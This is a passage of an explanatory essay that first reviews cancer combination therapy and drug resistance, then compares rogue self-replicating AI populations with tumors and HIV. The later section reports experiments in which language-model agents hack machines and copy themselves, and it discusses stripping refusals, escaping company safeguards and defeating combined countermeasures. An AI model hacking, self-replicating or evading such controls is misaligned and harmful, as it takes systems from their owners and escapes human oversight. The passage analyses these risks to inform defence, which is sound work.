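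To measure cross-resistance, the researchers treated lymphoma cells with a chemical that causes mutations, tagged a million of them with barcodes, and let them multiply. They then divided the cells among 18 cultures, gave each drug to three cultures, and left three untreated for comparison. A clone counted as resistant to a drug if its barcode became at least ten times as common, on average, across the three cultures given that drug.

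| Drugs resisted, out of rituximab, cyclophosphamide, doxorubicin and vincristine | Resistant clones |
|---|---|
| Any one drug | 2,000 to 13,000 |
| Any two | 30 to 300 |
| Any three | 1 to 10 |
| All four | none |

The researchers had to test each drug separately. If they had given all the drugs at once, they could not have told whether a surviving clone resisted every drug or only one of them very strongly.

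Some clones will resist two drugs by chance, so Palmer and colleagues calculated a cross-resistance score that corrects for this. Like the correlation in Pomeroy's formula, the score is 0 if resistance is independent and 1 if it overlaps completely. It averaged 0.016 across the drug combinations, compared with 0.69 between two experiments with the same drug, vincristine.

They also turned nearly every gene down or up, one at a time, to find single changes that cause resistance. Four genes caused resistance to three of the four drugs when turned down, but none caused resistance to all four drugs. They tested the effect of turning genes up on only the three chemotherapy drugs, and four genes caused resistance to all three. Most resistance genes protected cells from only one or two drugs. Extra drug pumps, for example, protected cells from doxorubicin and vincristine but not cyclophosphamide.

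The drugs in R-CHOP therefore meet the main condition of the multiplication rule fairly well. They also have mostly different side effects, so patients can take them together at nearly full doses. Palmer and colleagues reason that a patient often has more than 10¹⁰ lymphoma cells, so the five drugs would need to contribute an average of two or three log-kills each. Synergy isn't necessary if every drug is that strong. Targeted drugs aren't necessary either, since CHOP cured some patients before rituximab existed.

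But the experiment can't show that cross-resistance is low enough for a cure. Between 0.2 and 1 percent of the mutated cells resisted each drug, far more than the one in a million in Law's example. At a frequency of 1 percent, a cross-resistance score of 0.016 raises double resistance from one cell in 10,000 to about one in 3,900. If only one cell in a million resisted each drug, the same score would make double resistance 16,000 times as common as the multiplication rule predicts. A test of a million clones is too small to measure such rare resistance, and a patient has at least 10,000 times as many cells.

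The cell lines also differed from a patient's cancer. Prednisolone, the active form of prednisone, slowed the cells but did not kill them, perhaps because the lines came from patients who had already taken steroids. Rituximab can kill cells in several ways, but the experiment tested only one. The researchers also had to use a leukemia line when they increased the activity of genes, although they confirmed some of the results in lymphoma cells.

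Adding more drugs has often failed to improve results. In trials, regimens of six to eight drugs did no better than CHOP. Pomeroy and colleagues suspect that cells resistant to CHOP also resisted the extra drugs, though nobody has tested this. Doctors also had to reduce doses because the drugs' side effects overlapped, which may be another reason.

Replacing a drug has worked somewhat better. The POLARIX trial randomly assigned 879 patients to R-CHOP or to a version that replaced vincristine with polatuzumab vedotin, an antibody that carries a similar poison directly to B cells. The ASCO Post's *Combination Therapies for Diffuse Large B-Cell Lymphoma* reports that the benefit continued at five years, when 64.9 percent of patients on the new version were alive without progression, compared with 59.1 percent on R-CHOP. Overall survival was not significantly better.

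A later model of this lymphoma comes closer to a real prediction. *Data from A Model of Intratumor and Interpatient Heterogeneity Explains Clinical Trials* (2025) describes simulations that correctly predicted whether nine randomized trials in new patients would succeed, based on each drug's effect in patients who had relapsed. In a talk summary from Mathematical Oncology, Palmer says that his team made one such prediction before the trial's results came out. Predictions made after the results are known are weaker evidence, because researchers may adjust a model until it fits.

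### Two targeted drugs that cure a leukemia

Acute promyelocytic leukemia is the clearest case of a cancer cured with two targeted drugs. The disease depends on PML-RARA, an abnormal protein that comes from two fused genes and keeps white blood cells from maturing. Retinoic acid, a relative of vitamin A, binds to the RARA half of the protein, and arsenic trioxide binds to the PML half. Both drugs cause the cell to destroy the protein, after which the leukemia cells mature or die.

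The APL0406 trial compared retinoic acid plus arsenic with retinoic acid plus chemotherapy in patients with acute promyelocytic leukemia that was not high-risk. After 50 months, 97.3 percent of the arsenic group were alive without relapse or another treatment failure, compared with 80 percent of the chemotherapy group. In the arsenic group, 1.9 percent had relapsed, although treatment had lasted less than a year.

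Patients with high-risk disease have many more leukemia cells in their blood. In the APOLLO trial, published in 2025, these patients received the pair with a small amount of chemotherapy at the start. After two years, 88 percent were alive without relapse or treatment failure, compared with 71 percent of those given retinoic acid and standard chemotherapy.

This combination succeeds even though both drugs attack the same protein, much as BRAF and MEK inhibitors attack the same pathway. Mutations that block retinoic acid usually occur in the RARA half of the protein, while those that block arsenic occur in the PML half, so a cell that resists one drug is often still vulnerable to the other. The drugs also remove the protein. A melanoma cell can overcome a BRAF inhibitor by strengthening the signal from RAS, but a leukemia cell has no comparable way to replace PML-RARA.

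Plasticity also helps the patient here. The drugs push leukemia cells into a mature state in which they stop dividing and soon die, as normal white blood cells do. Most cells in a solid tumor have no such short-lived final state. This explanation also came after the fact, because doctors in China discovered that both drugs worked before anyone understood how they affected PML-RARA.

### Long control without a certain cure

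One drug is often enough for chronic myeloid leukemia. In the trial that established imatinib, 83 percent of the patients who started on it were alive after ten years. Newer drugs reduce the leukemia further. In the ASC4FIRST trial, 74 percent of patients on asciminib alone had about a thousandfold reduction in BCR-ABL after 96 weeks, compared with 52 percent on imatinib or another older drug.

Chronic myeloid leukemia depends heavily on one protein, BCR-ABL, and most of its cells are maturing and will die on their own. Only a small minority, the leukemia stem cells, can sustain the disease, so few cells can become resistant and cause a relapse. These advantages disappear if the disease progresses to blast crisis, when immature cells with additional mutations multiply rapidly. In an early trial of imatinib in blast crisis, median survival was about seven months. BCR-ABL was still present,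 so a cancer's early dependence on one protein doesn't guarantee lasting control.

Some patients can stop treatment. The EURO-SKI study followed more than 700 people who stopped their drugs after at least three years of treatment and at least one year with very low levels of leukemia. About half were still in remission two years later. Most relapses came within six months, and nearly all patients who relapsed regained control of the disease when they restarted treatment. Sensitive tests can still find BCR-ABL in some people who remain well, so some of their leukemia cells may still be alive.

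Chronic lymphocytic leukemia is a slow-growing cancer of B cells. Its cells depend on BCL2, a protein that keeps them from dying. The drug venetoclax blocks BCL2. In the CLL14 trial, patients took venetoclax with obinutuzumab, an antibody against CD20, and stopped after a year. Median progression-free survival was 76 months, compared with 36 months for chemotherapy with the same antibody. But only 53 percent of patients given venetoclax were free of progression after six years, and patients were still relapsing.

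The CLL17 trial, reported in December 2025, shows why a deep remission isn't the same as a cure. It randomly assigned 909 patients to one of three treatments.

| Treatment | No leukemia detectable in the blood after treatment | Alive without progression at three years |
|---|---|---|
| Venetoclax + obinutuzumab, for about a year | 73% | 81% |
| Venetoclax + ibrutinib, for about 15 months | 47% | 79% |
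| Ibrutinib alone, without stopping | 0% | 81% |

Ibrutinib alone controlled the disease as well as the combinations did for three years, even though tests could still find leukemia. The combinations' advantage is that patients could stop treatment. Resistance to venetoclax and to ibrutinib usually comes from different mutations, and patients tolerate the drugs at effective doses, but some leukemia cells evidently survive. These cells grow slowly, so a few survivors may take years to cause a relapse.

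An older chemotherapy combination called FCR probably cured some patients with this leukemia. In a long-running American study, 54 percent of those with a favorable genetic type were free of progression after almost 13 years, and no one in that group relapsed later than about ten and a half years. Venetoclax trials haven't run long enough to show whether relapses will also stop.

HER2-positive breast cancer has a strong driver too. Trastuzumab and pertuzumab bind to different parts of HER2 (de Lartigue, 2015), and patients can take both antibodies at full dose. In the CLEOPATRA trial in metastatic disease, adding pertuzumab to trastuzumab and chemotherapy raised median survival from 40.8 to 57.1 months. After eight years, 37 percent of patients on both antibodies were alive, compared with 23 percent of those who did not receive pertuzumab.

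That is much longer than most patients with melanoma survive on BRAF and MEK inhibitors, but most of these women still died. A PI3K mutation can make both antibodies less effective because it lets a cell keep growing with less signaling from HER2. In patients on both antibodies, median progression-free survival was 12.5 months if the cancer had such a mutation and 21.8 months if it didn't.

### Treatment after surgery

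Doctors often give drugs after surgeons have removed all visible cancer. If cell numbers matter, drugs that fail against metastatic disease should cure some patients at this stage. Suppose a combination kills all but one cancer cell in 100,000. A patient with 10¹¹ cancer cells would still have a million left. If surgery had reduced the total to 10,000, an average of 0.1 cells would survive the drugs, and about 90 percent of such patients would have none left.

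Surgery alone cures many patients, so only a trial with a comparison group can show what the drugs add. Trastuzumab provides some of the best evidence. In metastatic breast cancer, adding it to chemotherapy extended median survival by about five months in its first large trial. When given after surgery, it raised ten-year survival from 75 percent to 84 percent, according to a combined analysis of two trials with more than 4,000 patients. Women took it for only a year, so the drug probably cured some of them.

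Adding pertuzumab after surgery helped less. In the ten-year results of the APHINITY trial, presented in 2025, 91.6 percent of patients on both antibodies were alive, compared with 89.8 percent of those on trastuzumab without pertuzumab. Most patients would have done well without pertuzumab, which left little room for improvement.

DESTINY-Breast05, also reported in 2025, studied women who still had cancer in the breast or lymph nodes at surgery despite earlier drug treatment. After three years, 92.4 percent of those who then received trastuzumab deruxtecan were alive without invasive cancer, compared with 83.7 percent of those who received an older antibody-drug conjugate. Three years is too short to tell how many relapses the drug prevented and how many it postponed.

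BRAF and MEK inhibitors usually fail in advanced melanoma, but the COMBI-AD trial tested them after surgery. It randomly assigned 870 patients to a year of dabrafenib plus trametinib or to placebos. After five years, 52 percent of patients on the drugs were alive without relapse, compared with 36 percent on placebos. The drugs prevented or delayed relapse in about a quarter of the patients who would otherwise have relapsed by then.

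This is a real benefit, but much smaller than cell numbers alone would suggest. In Bozic's model, two drugs eradicate more than 90 percent of tumors just too small for a scan to detect, even if one mutation can defeat both. Some patients may have had many such tumors, which would lower the odds of eradicating them all. Drug-tolerant cells could also have outlasted the year of treatment. With up to ten years of follow-up, overall survival was better with the drugs, but the difference could still have been due to chance. Many patients in the placebo group took effective drugs after relapsing, which would make any survival benefit harder to detect.

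Imatinib for gastrointestinal stromal tumors is the clearest example of how delaying relapse can look like a cure. A European trial compared two years of imatinib after surgery with no further treatment in 908 patients.

| Time since the trial began | Free of relapse with imatinib | Free of relapse without it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 84% | 66% |
| 5 years | 70% | 63% |
| 10 years | 63% | 61% |

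Imatinib mostly stops these cells from growing without killing them all, so many tumors returned after patients stopped taking it. Reducing the number of cells makes resistance less likely, but it can't cure the patient if the cells that survive the drug later start growing again. Longer treatment may still help. In another trial of patients at high risk of relapse, 79 percent of those who took imatinib for three years were alive after ten years, compared with 65 percent of those who took it for one. But the difference in relapse-free survival had narrowed from 19 percentage points at five years to 11 at ten.

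## Whether rogue AI populations would resemble tumors or viruses

A cancer or an HIV infection returns when a few cells or viruses survive every drug and multiply. A rogue AI population, meaning many copies of an AI system that run and reproduce outside human control, could in principle recover from a shutdown in the same way. No such population was known as of October 2026. But that year researchers showed that AI programs can copy themselves from one computer to another, at least when the computers are easy to break into.

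### What the experiments found

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. Ordinary worms exploit a fixed list of software flaws, so people can stop them by fixing those flaws. WannaCry, a worm that locked hundreds of thousands of systems in 2017, spread through a flaw for which a fix had been available for months.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine. The model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone can run it on their own hardware. When the worm took over a machine with a graphics chip (GPU) powerful enough to run the model, it installed a copy there. On weaker devices it installed a lighter program that sent queries to a model on a stronger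 machine.

The researchers released the worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. They had planted at least one known weakness in each machine and installed no active defenses. In 15 trials of one week each, with no human help after the start, the worm gained administrator control of an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

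Guan and colleagues report that the worm took about five days to spread from one machine to about 16, half the network. That is four doublings, or one roughly every 30 hours. It was slower than ordinary worms because it had to query its model hundreds of times for each target. But by reading published warnings, it also exploited three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended.

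Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested a wider range of models in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The group told each model to break into a server with one simple flaw and set up a working copy of an AI model there. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

| Model carrying out the attack | Runs without a refusal | Runs that produced a working copy |
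|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 48 | 33% |

The Qwen models copied themselves, while the Claude and GPT models, which can't access their own weights, copied a Qwen model. Success rates rose so quickly from one release to the next that these figures probably understate what newer models can do.

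Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on one machine with a single instruction, and it spread to three more machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it. In repeated tests with the larger Qwen model, 9 percent of attempts succeeded at the second machine and 6 percent at the third.

Like HIV, an AI population grows only if each copy produces more than one new copy before something removes it. With a success rate of 9 percent, that would take more than 11 attempts per copy. Each successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. At one attempt an hour, a copy could make 240 attempts in 10 days and produce about 22 new copies. That assumes an endless supply of vulnerable machines with suitable chips. Air and colleagues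 gave their models the address of each target, and they think finding such machines would probably be the main bottleneck in practice.

In October, two researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, warned that small AI models may be months away from copying themselves across cheaper hardware, such as TV boxes and smart ovens (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). They expect such a population to double in days. One model with 9 billion weights got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

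*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes two of the tests. In one, Anthropic's team ran a model with 26 billion weights across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. In the other, a stronger model, GLM-5.2, reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials.

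The team had left an entry point on those devices open without a password, and it treats the result as an upper limit. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that other security measures were also missing. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarizes critics' further objection that the tests don't show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere. If every copy depends on an outside model, defenders can stop them all by cutting off that model. Zhou and Freeman wrote that they did not yet have a full rogue replicator, though they expected small models to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026.

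In Guan's and Palisade's experiments, people told the programs to spread. Air and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication, although its measure of the ability to self-replicate rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. Also in 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models and found no credible threat of self-replication, though the models completed many of the necessary steps. A rogue population may therefore be more likely to start with a person who releases it than with an AI system that escapes on its own.

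### Could the copies evolve?

A population can spread without evolving, but one that evolves is harder to control, because each countermeasure favors the copies that withstand it. In *Evolvable AI*, published in the journal PNAS in April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued that AI systems may soon evolve in this way. The paper distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which the environment selects and whatever copies itself best becomes most common.

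They expect such evolution to be fast. According to a release from HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, an AI system could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* also compares AI systems to bacteria, which can become resistant to an antibiotic by taking up genes that unrelated bacteria have already evolved. A language model might similarly predict which abilities it needs to survive, then find existing code that provides them.

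Melanoma cells that switch on neural crest programs reuse a solution that evolved for the embryo. Rogue AI systems could similarly reuse existing code, although this comparison is an inference. A cancer cell is mostly limited to the instructions in its own DNA, while an AI system with internet access could use almost any published code.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagreed in a July PNAS letter, *Domesticated, not feral: Why evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat* (cited in *Is evolvable AI a threat?* on the blog prior probability). Domestication is a breeder scenario. Farmers choose which animals reproduce, and over many generations the animals become tamer and more useful to farmers. Companies and their customers likewise choose which AI models to develop, copy and retire. As long as they do, a model that resists control is likely to have fewer successors.

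Both sides think that the debate about AI needs more evolutionary thinking and pays too much attention to the threshold of human-level intelligence, according to Quillette's *Why AI is not about to go feral* (2026). Müller and colleagues also accept that breeder-like control makes a catastrophe less likely. But they worry that an evolvable system might escape that control, so they want people to keep absolute, centralized control over AI reproduction. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how long human control will last.

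Guan's worm partly supports each side. No company could have withdrawn it, because it ran a published model on machines it had taken over. Centralized control of reproduction may already be impossible for models that anyone can download. But the worm did not clearly evolve, since every copy used the same unaltered model and the researchers had not told the worm to improve itself.

The worm did show hints of heritable variation, however. New copies received some of the information their parents had gathered about the network, and the worm rewrote its own code several times after a failed attempt. If a copy passed on a rewrite that helped it spread, the population would meet Maley's three conditions for natural selection. A week in a network of 33 machines is too short to show whether that would happen.

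Even if Boudry is right about evolution, such a worm could still be dangerous, because a criminal who releases a program and keeps improving it is also a breeder.

### How an AI population compares with a tumor and HIV

Neither Guan's network nor Palisade's had active defenses, so there is no direct evidence of how an AI population would respond to several countermeasures at once, such as fixing flaws, blocking connections and switching off machines. The AI entries in this table combine experimental findings with inferences from them.

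| Cause of escape | Advanced tumor | HIV | AI population | Basis for the AI entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | often 10⁹ to 10¹¹ cells | about 10⁸ newly infected cells a day | about 20 in tests, perhaps hundreds of thousands in a large outbreak | Guan and colleagues for the tests; inference from WannaCry for the outbreak |
| Inherited variety | many clones | many mutants, most of them weakened | very little at first | Guan and colleagues |
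| Single changes that defeat several countermeasures | common | rare across drug classes | likely when defenses share a weak point | inference, with examples from Guan and colleagues |
| Changed behavior without a mutation or new weights | common | mainly dormancy | common | Air and colleagues; Guan and colleagues |
| Sharing of solutions | mostly from parent cell to daughter | possible when two viruses infect one cell | fast, between any connected copies | Guan and colleagues |
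| Harm from countermeasures | often limits the dose | usually mild | depends on the network | inference |

**Small numbers and low variety** favor the defender. At one doubling every 30 hours, a single copy would need about three weeks to become 100,000, if it never ran out of vulnerable machines. A large tumor has a million times as many cells. The AI population would also be far more uniform, because computers normally copy files exactly and can check the result, while HIV often miscopies its genes. All 100,000 copies could have identical weights, with no equivalent of the resistant cells that Bozic's model predicts before treatment.

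Counting copies may still underestimate the chances of escape, because an AI program can try one approach after another, whereas a cancer cell either has a particular mutation or lacks it. Guan and colleagues found that individual attacks often failed, but copies kept returning to difficult machines until something worked. If 100,000 copies each tried 100 approaches a day, they would make 10 million attempts daily. People could also add variety by releasing several models or retraining one.

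A uniform population also has a disadvantage for defenders. If something in one copy's weights lets it get past a countermeasure, all the other copies probably can too.

### Changes that defeat several countermeasures

AI companies can train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its output, limit how much a customer uses it and close suspicious accounts. The last three work only when the model runs on the company's computers, so a program that runs an open-weight model on stolen hardware avoids them all at once. The closest case in cancer is T315I, a mutation that makes leukemia resistant to three drugs at once. Further training can remove the refusals, as Air and colleagues point out.

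Security programs on a single machine can also share a weakness, since a worm with administrator control may be able to disable all of them. Guan's team assumed that the worm could alter any protection inside a virtual machine, so the team put its safety barriers in the system that ran those machines, out of the worm's reach.

Of the four barriers, one blocked outgoing traffic by default, another supplied stored software in place of internet access, a third closed the remaining routes out of the laboratory's servers, and a fourth kept the worm from starting anywhere else. Guan and colleagues say that nobody has deployed the worm outside this environment. This is the closest these experiments come to testing combined countermeasures, and it is encouraging, but it is not a strong test because nobody had told the worm to break out. The barriers also relied on the same underlying system, so a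 serious flaw there might have weakened several of them at once.

As with HIV drugs, which work best in combination when they attack different steps, defenses against rogue AI should work best when they act in different places. Two security programs on one machine may fail together, but this is less likely with a program on the machine, a block in the network and a separate control over the power supply. A stolen administrator password could still get past more than one of these.

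### Different behavior from the same weights

In Palisade's tests, identical models often behaved differently. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused to attack the first server in 77 of 124 runs, the second in none of 114, and the third in 327 of 421. Air and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions, which probably explains some of the difference, but the runs without refusals also had different outcomes. Copies also used several methods to transfer the model and set it up differently on each new machine, so a defender who learned to recognize one copy could have missed the next.

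The way an AI program changes its behavior looks much more like plasticity in cancer than resistance in HIV. A melanoma cell can become drug-tolerant without a mutation, and an AI program can act differently without new weights, because of new instructions, new information or the result of its last attempt. It can also write those changes down and pass them on, which gives behavior a form of inheritance that lasts as long as the notes do.

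Unlike a cell, an AI agent can plan, so it could read about a countermeasure and prepare a way around it before encountering it.

The experiments can't show how often a change in behavior would defeat several countermeasures at once. Guan's team deliberately gave its worm no means of hiding, and the worm left consistent traces, such as unusual network connections and the same passwords reused on many machines. A worm designed to hide might not leave such traces.

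### An invented example

Suppose 100,000 rogue copies are running and defenders use three countermeasures at the same time. Each one misses 1 copy in 1,000. If the misses are independent, the expected number of survivors is

100,000 × (1/1,000)³ = 0.0001

Now suppose that 1 copy in 10,000 behaves in a way that evades all three. The expected number rises to

100,000 × (1/10,000 + (1/1,000)³) ≈ 10

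A fourth countermeasure of the same kind would not change this. If those 10 copies doubled every 30 hours, there would be 100,000 again in about 17 days. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation applies to tolerant cancer cells, whether they survive two drugs or five.

The average leaves out something that matters more for AI than for cancer, which is how alike the copies are.

| Assumption | Expected survivors | What usually happens |
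|---|---|---|
| The three countermeasures miss copies independently | 0.0001 | No copy survives |
| 1 copy in 10,000 evades all three, and copies differ from one another | 10 | About 10 copies survive |
| All copies behave alike, with a 1 in 10,000 chance that their shared behavior evades all three | 10 | No copy survives, but once in 10,000 cases all of them do |

The last two rows have the same average but very different consequences. Copies that vary will almost always leave a few survivors, as a tumor does. Identical copies will nearly always disappear, but in the rare cases when the countermeasures fail, all of them will survive. These rare failures resemble the jackpots in Luria and Delbrück's cultures.

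Sharing between AI copies makes the estimate in the first row too optimistic. Of the 100,000 copies, about 100 can evade the first countermeasure, another 100 the second and another 100 the third. In a tumor, these would be separate cells, and each would die from the drugs it couldn't resist. But if the AI copies exchange what they know before the countermeasures remove them, one copy can learn how to evade all three and send that information to the rest.

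Guan's worm already had a simple version of this. Its copies put the passwords they found in a shared store, so a copy on one machine could use a password that another copy had just stolen elsewhere.

If defenders introduce countermeasures one at a time, the copies can solve each one and spread the solution. Cutting communication between copies first, then using the countermeasures together, would bring the population closer to the independent case. The argument for giving cancer drugs together rather than in turn is similar, though the danger there is regrowth between drugs, not communication.

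### Harm to the host network

Defenders face a version of the toxicity problem in cancer treatment, because companies use the same hardware and software as a rogue copy would. Air and colleagues note that large model transfers and machines running language models are routine in AI work. Blocking all of them would stop a rogue population but also a lot of legitimate business.

The side effects of countermeasures can add up, as those of drugs do. In another invented case, a network has a million clean machines, and each of the three countermeasures wrongly shuts down 1 percent of them. Together they would shut down about 30,000 clean machines. Much as doctors reduce doses to limit side effects, defenders could act only when at least two of the three raise an alarm, which would cut the number to about 300. But a rogue copy would then have to evade only two countermeasures to survive, and the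 expected number of survivors among 100,000 copies would rise from 0.0001 to 0.3.

Networks have a large advantage over patients because a company can switch off an infected machine, erase it and reinstall its software from a clean backup, while a doctor can't do the same with a liver. But some machines are harder to take offline. WannaCry disrupted the UK's National Health Service, and shutting down hospital computers to stop a worm could cause some of the same harm. The margin between an effective countermeasure and a damaging one would probably be wide in an office and narrow in a hospital or power station.

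### Hardware, electricity and large files

An AI program needs much more from its host than a virus does. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests occupies about 119 gigabytes, roughly 70 times the information in the DNA of a human cell. Copying it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take more than two and a half hours. The model also needs two high-end GPUs to run. Smaller Qwen models run on one, but only a small fraction of internet servers have suitable chips.

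Defenders can look for large files, busy chips and unfamiliar programs. A machine's owner can also stop a copy by cutting the power. In Guan's tests, weaker machines couldn't run the AI model themselves and depended on those with GPUs, so defenders might be able to concentrate on a minority of machines. Chronic myeloid leukemia depends on its stem cells in a similar way. This parallel is an inference, and it is limited because the worm switched to another GPU machine when one stopped responding. Defenders would therefore have to remove nearly all the GPU machines at about the same time.

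Guan's network was also unusually easy to cross, because every machine could reach every other. Guan and colleagues say that even basic barriers between parts of a network would greatly limit the spread. Fixing flaws before the worm finds them would too. Cleaning a machine without fixing its flaw achieves less, because surviving copies can break in again.

These advantages may shrink. Anthropic's TV boxes are slow, but they are cheap, and their owners are unlikely to watch them closely. Smaller models need smaller files but make more mistakes. Saxton installed a 768-megabyte model on a home computer and told it which three devices it could control. The model then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. A population of such models could easily copy its files but would have difficulty doing much else.

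Switching off a machine doesn't remove a copy from its disk, so the copy could start again when the power returns, much as HIV returns from dormant DNA in infected cells. New copies could also come from outside the population. In some of Palisade's tests, the program downloaded a model from Hugging Face, a public website for AI models, though nobody had suggested it. Even if defenders erased every rogue copy, the published weights would remain, and someone could use them to start another population.

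### Tumor, virus or neither

A tumor would be a better model than a virus if rogue copies varied, if a change in one copy could defeat several countermeasures, and if defenders could not use them at full strength without damaging the network. Adding more of the same kind of countermeasure would then help little. Defenders would do better to look for one that works against the surviving copies, and to act while the population was small.

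HIV would be the better model if escape required several separate solutions that the copies could not easily share, and if defenders could keep their countermeasures in place for years. Three good countermeasures might then keep the population small even if dormant copies remained, and long-term control might be a more realistic aim than eradication.

Neither comparison would hold if copies could plan around a countermeasure or spread a solution faster than defenders could remove them, because the shares of copies that evade each countermeasure would no longer be stable numbers that could be multiplied together. Both comparisons would also fail if every copy stayed identical, didn't learn and depended on a few machines. The population would then be an ordinary computer worm, apart from its unusually large file, and a single countermeasure might be enough to stop it.

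Guan's worm falls between these cases. Its small numbers and identical weights would make it easier to eradicate than a tumor, but its changing behavior and shared passwords are reasons to doubt that three countermeasures would fail independently. An experiment could test this by running the same worm against three defenses, separately and together, and counting the surviving copies. If far more copies survived the combination than expected from the separate results, that would be evidence that some means of escape worked against more than one defense. Repeating the test with communication between copies cut off would show how much of the extra survival came from sharing.
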